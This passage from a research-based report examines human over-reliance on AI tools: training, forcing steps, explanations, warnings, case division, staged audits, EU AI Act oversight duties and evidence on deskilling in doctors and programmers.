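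The 14-point fall among people given GPT-4 without the overview is well established for this task. The further fall of nearly 11 points among those who saw the overview is less certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range for the overview's effect from a 1-point gain to a 22-point loss. This is not enough to show that prompting lessons generally make people's judgement worse. But an employer who had measured only the shoe tasks would have judged the course a success and had no warning of the possible problem.

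The brand task was also the only one of its kind in the experiment, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may be able to do such a task. A current model might well read the interviews properly. The consultants' difficulty would then recur with whatever work that model still gets wrong, and that work may be harder to identify in advance.

### Why training might increase over-reliance

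One possible reason is that the overview helped consultants get an answer quickly, and they spent less time examining it. They spent about five minutes less on the brand task than consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, and this difference is better established than the difference in accuracy. They could have spent some of the saved time on the interview notes, which contained the information they needed.

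Good prompting can also make wrong work look better. Graders who did not know the right answer gave consultants with AI higher marks for coherence, even when their recommendations were wrong. Someone who has learned to ask for a structured, well-supported argument may find the result more convincing than a vague one, and so may the manager who reviews it.

Trainers also tend to demonstrate what a tool does well. If the tool succeeds in all eight of a trainer's examples, a trainee who adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count would estimate its accuracy at 90%. That estimate would be reasonable if the examples were a random sample of the trainee's work, but a trainer will usually have picked them because they worked. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to switch to its advice, which fits this explanation, though their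 study didn't test any training.

Training can lead people to accept more errors by increasing use, even if their judgement doesn't change. If one in ten law students who used the model copied a false claim from it, with or without training, the rise in use that Chen and Bao found would increase the number who did so from 2.6 to 4.1 in every 100 students.

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how much of the work the tool can't handle. Suppose better prompting adds $1 of value to each task the tool can handle, and a wrong recommendation costs $100. If training makes people 10.6 percentage points more likely to be wrong on tasks the tool can't handle, it costs an average of $10.60 on each of those tasks. Training is then worthwhile only if such tasks make up less than 1/(1 + 10.6), or about 8.6%, of the work. New users can't easily estimate this share because they don't yet know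 where the tool fails.

### Teaching people to recognise errors

A study of schoolchildren comes closer to measuring the skill that matters for over-reliance. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. Pupils then discussed faulty answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a given prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt if necessary.

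Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chat assistant. None of the problems had appeared in the workshop. Each came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers didn't tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the model needed for a good answer.

Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the deficient prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% for those who did not. When they used one unchanged, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Combining these rates gives a rough estimate that pupils neither changed a deficient prompt nor questioned the answer 21% of the time after the workshop and 48% of the time without it.

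Pupils who took the workshop accepted good prompts about as often as the others did, so it doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of everything. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks like a reduction in discrimination loss, not just lower reliance. The trained pupils' final answers were also modestly better.

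Still, this was not a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed even without the workshop. The faults were also of a kind that is often visible, such as an overly general answer to a vague question, whereas a false drug dose can look just like a right one. Clerc and colleagues did not teach or test checking facts against outside sources, which employees would often need to do.

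The study also gives employers a reason not to evaluate training with a questionnaire. Pupils' own reports of their views of AI and of how well they monitored their thinking did not reliably predict how they used the assistant or how well they did.

Evidence from professionals is more discouraging but harder to interpret. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors had all taken a course on AI. The course didn't prevent this, but the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It is also unclear how much the West Point cadets' instruction in AI contributed to their better results.

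### What employers offer and what European law asks for

Most people who use AI at work have no access to AI training from their employer. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (2026) reports on a representative American survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran in November 2025. Of employed respondents, 39% had used AI in their job in the past year, but only 15.9% said their employer offered training in it. Even if everyone with access to training also used AI, 59% of users would still have had no access.

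About 38% of workers said such training was important to them, mainly because it would make their job easier (68.0%) and raise their productivity (56.7%). Among workers who already used AI, 19% said their tasks took longer because they were still learning.

The survey also asked people without access to training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that offered it extensively. The average was 11.4%, or $5,700 on a salary of $50,000, but 61% would give up nothing. People who already had access said they would need an average raise of 24.2% to take a job without it. Liberty Street Economics suggests that people may dislike losing a benefit more than they like gaining one, or that training is more common in jobs where AI is more useful. These answers to a hypothetical question show how much workers value training. They don't measure whether it works, and people with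 access have not necessarily taken a course.

AI training is also a legal matter in the European Union. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) describes the EU AI Act as requiring deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to have a sufficient level of AI literacy. Article 4, as the EU adopted it in 2024, is a little softer. It requires both providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others who operate AI for them are sufficiently AI-literate. These measures must take account of those people's knowledge, experience and training, and of where and on whom the system will be used.

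This duty began to apply in February 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such measures, so employers may need to check which wording is in force. The 2024 text does not require a particular course or a test of whether staff can recognise wrong output. A company could train all its staff to write prompts without learning whether they over-rely on AI.

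### Which training has evidence behind it?

What training should cover depends on its aim. A very short session is probably enough for an employer who wants more people to try a tool. Advice on prompting can improve routine work that the model already does well, but it should come with examples of similar-looking work that the model gets wrong. The consultants' experiment doesn't prove that such examples would have helped, but it shows the problem they would need to address.

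The most promising way to teach people to recognise errors is the French workshop's combination of explaining why models fail and then having people practise judging answers and deciding what to ask next, though the evidence for it comes from one school. People new to a subject may also benefit from a map of its main topics or a structured way to question the model. There is much less evidence for making colleagues follow a fixed routine with AI, at least when the routine depends on everyone being able to join a call.

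What people practise probably matters more than how long they train. An extra hour of study a day didn't help beginners in Texas, while two hours of practice seem to have changed how French pupils questioned a model. However, no study here compared long and short versions of the same course on recognising errors.

It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Gap's employees used their training on the same day, and the French pupils waited two days before their test. The bank trial's planned follow-up covers weeks 5 to 8, but measures only how much people use the tools. An employer who trains staff once, at the start of the early period, is therefore relying on effects that researchers have hardly followed beyond the first week. The model may also change after the training, which would make lessons about its particular faults out of date. A habit of checking whether an answer fits the question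 should remain useful for longer, if people keep it up.

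## Which ways of working catch errors while a tool is immature?

An organisation can also change the work itself, so that catching errors depends less on what people remember from a course. This usually takes more time, and sometimes leads people to reject good advice.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that stops people from accepting an answer without thinking. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), used a simulated AI and predates chat assistants. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice straight away, while others had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

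When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. For people who faced a forcing step, the figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing step recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all meals, however, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56% and 57%), so forcing must have led people to reject some good advice. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/24). The averages are too imprecise to take that figure literally, but forcing seems better suited to the early period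 than to a mature tool. It may still be worthwhile at lower error rates if accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

Asking staff which version they like would be a poor way to choose one, because people who liked a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce the AI's influence.

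### Questioning the AI's plan

A chat assistant may produce several pages, which is too much for users to sensibly write themselves first as a check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead had people question the plan an assistant makes before it writes. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up council meeting minutes. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans and carried them over into the drafts.

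One group had to say what the AI was assuming in at least one step. Another picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who considered assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered failures missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one in over-reliance. Neither question did clearly better than the "Proceed" button, although the abstract presents the question about assumptions as a success.

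A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicted the raw results in two ways. It found that the question about assumptions made people less accurate than no question, and that people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors. Both results would make sense if the analysis had counted wrong judgements as right ones. In that case, people were more accurate with the question about assumptions than with the button. As published, the study provides weak support for either question.

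The groups reported similar mental effort overall. In separate interviews, though, some people found the question about failures taxing, and one said it interrupted their train of thought.

### When explanations help

Explanations may not help users catch an AI's errors, even though one would expect a wrong answer to come with a bad reason. Several studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. People may treat any reason as a sign of competence.

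Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photographed meal and explain its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total, so a user has little reason to check it.

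In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, and they helped more when they were easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer paid more.

A good explanation makes a tool's output easier to check, which gives users reason to keep checking even when the tool makes far fewer errors. In the earlier example, a check cost 5 and was worth making when the error rate was above 6.25%. Cutting that cost to 1 would lower the threshold to 1.25%.

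Recent studies of language models disagree about explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged answers that an AI had drawn from a document. Those who also saw a language model's explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than those who had only the document. People who instead saw the most relevant passages accepted fewer answers.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite with law-school admission questions. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The second group accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

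A law-school question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a bad explanation is fairly easy to catch. That can't be the whole reason, because in the earlier law-school experiment led by Bansal, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The newer explanations may have been easier to follow.

Linking an answer to its sources can also help, but few people open the links, according to research cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The maze studies suggest making it quicker to check the source, perhaps by showing the relevant sentence beside the answer.

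### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people play clinicians and sort 60 images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI labelled each image and was always wrong about one kind, which had a 60–40 split and appeared ten times. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten images.

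| Experiment | Warning | With warning | With AI but no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Same as experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

A third group in experiment 1 read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20% of the images. The difference between this group and the one told that 20% were wrong could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording matters.

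Experiment 3 repeated experiment 2 almost exactly, but this time the warning barely helped while the AI was on. The experiment also included people who worked without AI, and they misclassified only 4% of the images. The AI had therefore made people much worse at a task they could do easily.

The people with AI in experiment 3 followed many of its mistakes even though they knew it made them. More than 80% said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A general warning doesn't tell people which answers to doubt, and Vicente and Matute did not test a warning that named the kind of image that caused problems.

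The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had seen the warning misclassified 15% of these images, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never had AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the benefit is uncertain.

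### Showing people the tool's limits

Showing users how a tool fails might be more useful than warning them that it can. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) introduced 418 British adults to an AI that assessed photographs of skin for cancer. One group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. Other groups saw ordinary examples or none. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the AI in 15 cases.

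The demonstration had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with having no examples, it changed people's ratings of individual cases, but not their overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for earlier attitudes. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because people never learned which assessments were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Differences between sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual cases matched the AI's accuracy, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which compares a person's trust with the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw, so it can change with the cases even if trust stays the same. Differences between sets of cases explained 6.4% of the variation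 in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained 5.4%. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have accepted fewer wrong assessments.

Showing people how accurate AI tools are can steer them away from bad tools but still leave them relying too little on good ones. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy led people to choose better systems but not to hand over more work. Even people with full information about quality gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost roughly a fifth of what they could have earned.

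### Dividing the cases

These measures leave every decision to a person assisted by the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to work out which decisions the AI should make alone.

The method compares two success rates. Let *x* be the model's adjusted estimate of the chance that a statement is true. If the model decides alone, its probability of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements with that estimate that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. When *V*(*x*) is larger than the model's probability of being right, a person should classify the statement. Otherwise, the model should.

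When the model's estimate, *x*, was 50%, the model could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. At 81%, people were right about 78% of the time, so the model would have done better alone. The best division gave people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, a little under half of them, and left the rest to the model.

The economists used *V* from the first stage of the experiment to predict the results of several arrangements in the second. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result.

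| Arrangement | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the model's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
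| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest with estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the model was more accurate than giving them all to either, and it more than halved the time people spent. Showing people the estimates for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

People did badly on the confident cases partly because they gave the model too little weight, mainly out of overconfidence in their own evidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. The economists estimate that correcting people's confidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their view of the model's evidence. Reduced effort mattered much less than underweighting the model.

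Dividing cases between people and an immature tool is risky. It requires reliable probabilities, which a developer can get only by comparing the tool's estimates with many known answers, perhaps again after each update. It also treats all errors as equally bad unless the organisation includes how serious each one is in the calculation. Nobody looks at the cases the tool decides, so a new fault there could go unnoticed.

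### Introducing a tool in stages

One way to get those known answers is to run the tool in parallel. It processes real cases, but staff decide as before without seeing its output, so its errors can't mislead them. Experts then establish the right answers for a sample of cases and check both the tool's output and the staff's decisions against them. The results also give a first idea of which cases people handle better than the tool. Penda's hidden alerts for its comparison group in 2025 worked in a similar way.

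During parallel running, the organisation pays for the tool and the experts but gets no benefit from the tool's output. Parallel running also can't show whether staff will accept the tool's mistakes, so the next stage is to give the tool to a small group and audit what they accept.

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If experts find no errors in a random sample of *n* outputs, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. After a clean sample of 100, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes a clean sample of 300.

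Random samples can also miss errors in rare types of case. Suppose a clinic's tool produces 1,000 outputs a week, 50 of them about infants, and that 10 of those 50 are wrong. A random sample of 100 outputs will contain, on average, one of the ten errors. Reviewing all 50 outputs about infants would find all ten, if the experts recognise them.

The audit can do more good if its results go back to the people who accepted the outputs. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people more cautious with a tool that had been wrong. But a light audit provides feedback slowly. If a clinician uses the tool 20 times a day, it is wrong 8% of the time and experts review one output in 20, the clinician will hear about an error roughly every 12 working days. Reviewing one in four would shorten this to two or three days but require five times as many reviews. It therefore makes sense to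 audit heavily at first and cut back later.

The evidence for staged introduction is thin. The case for it relies on this kind of reasoning and the experience of individual organisations such as Penda, rather than on trials comparing it with giving everyone the tool at once. The best audit rate is equally uncertain.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

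The article also names automation bias, and it requires providers to supply the system so that overseers can remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much. This is a weaker requirement than showing that overseers catch errors. Most people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that the AI made mistakes and still did far worse than people without it. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

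For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Organisations should check the current version of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

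## Does using AI wear away the skill needed to catch its errors?

The kind of human oversight Article 14 describes works only if the overseer can recognise a wrong answer, which usually takes some ability to do the work without the tool. People who use the tool get less practice at that work, so they can get worse at spotting its errors even as they become more skilled at operating it.

Deskilling can mean that an expert loses a skill, which practice might restore, or that a beginner never learns it. Such a beginner can't notice the gap by comparing their work with an earlier standard.

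### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but to catch one it has missed, the doctor has to search the bowel wall much as they would without it. Catching the software's omissions therefore takes almost the same skill as finding adenomas unaided.

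Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

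The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. But their total workload may have risen less than the number of examinations in the study, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones at least partly replaced screening.

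A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences probably remained. Zhou also points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had the software, though the difference could be due to chance. If the drop is real, either the software did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

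The fall was also uneven across doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large drops at the centres that started highest.

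If the fall was real, it may have been a change of habit. Osmani doubts that somebody with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less thoroughly when the software is off, but could probably recover from this faster than from a true loss of skill.

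### Later studies of colonoscopy

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

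| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group's detection rate after using the software differed significantly from its rate beforehand, so the trial found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

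However, the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also practised for well over a year between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

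*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who, like those in Poland, worked both with and without AI. A Japanese centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones stayed about the same. But the study covered only one centre, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

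A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But distraction seems unlikely to make doctors miss half of all cancers, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

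The later studies make a lasting loss of skill less likely, but they don't show that the Polish result was a fluke. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating.

### Programmers learning something new

Beginners are at risk for a different reason. A tool may do the tasks they would have learned from. When surgical robots let one expert control the whole operation, trainees had less to do, and the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working.

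Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

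The assistant did not make people significantly faster. People who used it averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, which implies a gap closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how the library fails.

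Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
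| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The people who did worst had left the assistant to find the errors, and they were also the slowest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

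### Open and guarded tutors

Researchers have to assign how people use AI to find out whether the style of use matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a 2025 experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics classes, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). Some students practised with ordinary access to GPT-4. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their grades in a later exam without AI were 17% lower. Other students practised with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. Their practice grades also rose, and they did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

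This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the programmers' six styles, because the students did not choose which version they used. It also shows that grades for work done with AI can be misleading. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought students with the ordinary version were learning more than those without AI, when they were learning less.

### Students who learned more with AI

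The main experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, suggests the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. About half of the students could use any AI tool, and the rest could use only traditional resources.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. The others averaged 56.3%. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead of the others' average of 50.0%. They also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI. These gains are modest. The first test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of one question.

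Students with AI spent no more time learning than the others, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most who used AI mainly asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the first day, but this advantage was gone a week later. That fits the results from Turkey, but this group was only about seven students, or 9% of AI users.

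*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) also found no harm on average. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. People with less education who had used the assistant still did better than those who had not, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. The gain for people with more education was smaller still and could have been due to chance.

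People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the first task whether or not they put in much effort. On the follow-up questions, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. The questions came immediately and concerned the same case, so they tested people's understanding of that case, not their ability to solve a new one. As with the programmers, people chose how much effort to put in.

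### Years of practice, then a contest without AI

All these experiments cover short periods. Yao instead examined records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs of AI use gained slightly less skill, as measured by contest ratings. Each additional standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had qualified for two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. In one of these competitions, among entrants who had joined Codeforces in the AI era, those whose signs of AI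 use had increased more before the contest tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.055).

Yao interprets this to mean that people who let AI replace their practice seldom qualify, while those who do qualify have used it to practise better. The signs may instead partly measure skill, because good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt. But then the pattern should have been just as strong among competitors who joined before the AI era, and it was significantly weaker. Still, the shift in how people practised didn't closely match the release of any AI tool, so the study is at most suggestive.

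### What separates the good results from the bad

The most consistent difference is whether learners still do the part of the work that teaches the skill. The Turkish students who received hints still had to solve the problems. Chess players who train against computers also have to find their own moves, and this training raised their ratings by about 11 points a year, according to research cited by Yao.

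The incentives differed too. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to hurry and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. Most jobs are more like the programmers' arrangement, so the students' results may be too optimistic a guide to what happens at work.

The tests also measured different things. An AI's explanation may be an excellent way to learn facts about gene editing, but learning to find faults in code probably takes practice at finding them. Of these tests, the programmers' debugging questions came closest to measuring the skill of catching an AI tool's errors, and people who had used AI fell furthest behind on those questions.

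Prior knowledge seems to help people learn from a tool. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes, AI improved the drafts of those who used it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers among them did better than colleagues who never had it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The support agents who kept some of their speed during outages show that less skilled workers can also learn from a tool, at least when its suggestions are usually good.

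In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise learners need to screen AI output, and argue that this burden falls hardest on weaker students. At a British university, a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before first-year economics students saw them. The share of exam marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth. However, no group received unchecked materials, so the gain may have come from having extra materials, or from students moving revision time to the half of the course that had them.

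### When a lost skill no longer matters

Few people mind being bad at long division, because calculators are reliable and nearly always at hand. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a job less may put their attention to better use elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

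For availability, there is a simple condition. Let *G* be the gain in performance when the tool is on, compared with unaided work before it arrived, and *D* the loss when it is off. Users do better overall if the share of work they do without the tool is below:

*D* and *G* → *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, so *G* would be 8 points. If *D* is the 6 points from Poland, an occasional outage would be a minor problem, because doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the software was off in fewer than 57% of examinations (8/14).

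But *G* may be smaller than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost skill through using AI on other patients, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. If the true gain is 2 points, the threshold falls to 25%. *G* can also shrink over time, because a doctor who searches less carefully while using the software will catch fewer of the growths it misses.

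This second kind of loss matters most while a tool is immature. Staff who can catch errors prevent a good deal of harm when the tool is wrong in one case out of ten, but little when it is almost never wrong.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. The records would at least reveal a decline like the Polish one before an AI outage exposed it. No one knows how much practice people need, and the amount probably differs between an expert maintaining a skill and a trainee still learning it.

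## How does the period of over-reliance end?

How long an organisation needs to preserve its staff's unaided skills depends on how long those staff will need to catch the tools' errors. Breast screening and aviation have used automated help for decades, but there is no good evidence in either field that experience alone taught users how far to rely on it. Both fields now depend heavily on rules about who checks what. Lawyers keep submitting invented citations to courts, and neither better AI nor penalties have clearly solved the problem.

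### Four possible endings

Over-reliance on a tool could end in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

- *The tool becomes reliable enough to use unchecked.* Its error rate on the cases it actually receives would be lower than the rate of undetected errors under the old way of working. This would have to hold for rare and serious cases as well as on average.
- *Users become calibrated.* The same people, using the same version, would accept fewer of its wrong answers as they gained experience, without rejecting more of its right ones.
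- *The organisation or the law imposes checks.* Fewer errors would reach patients, customers or courts once the checks began, even if users were as ready as ever to accept wrong answers.
- *The organisation removes the person from the decision.* The tool alone would do at least as well as the person and the tool together.

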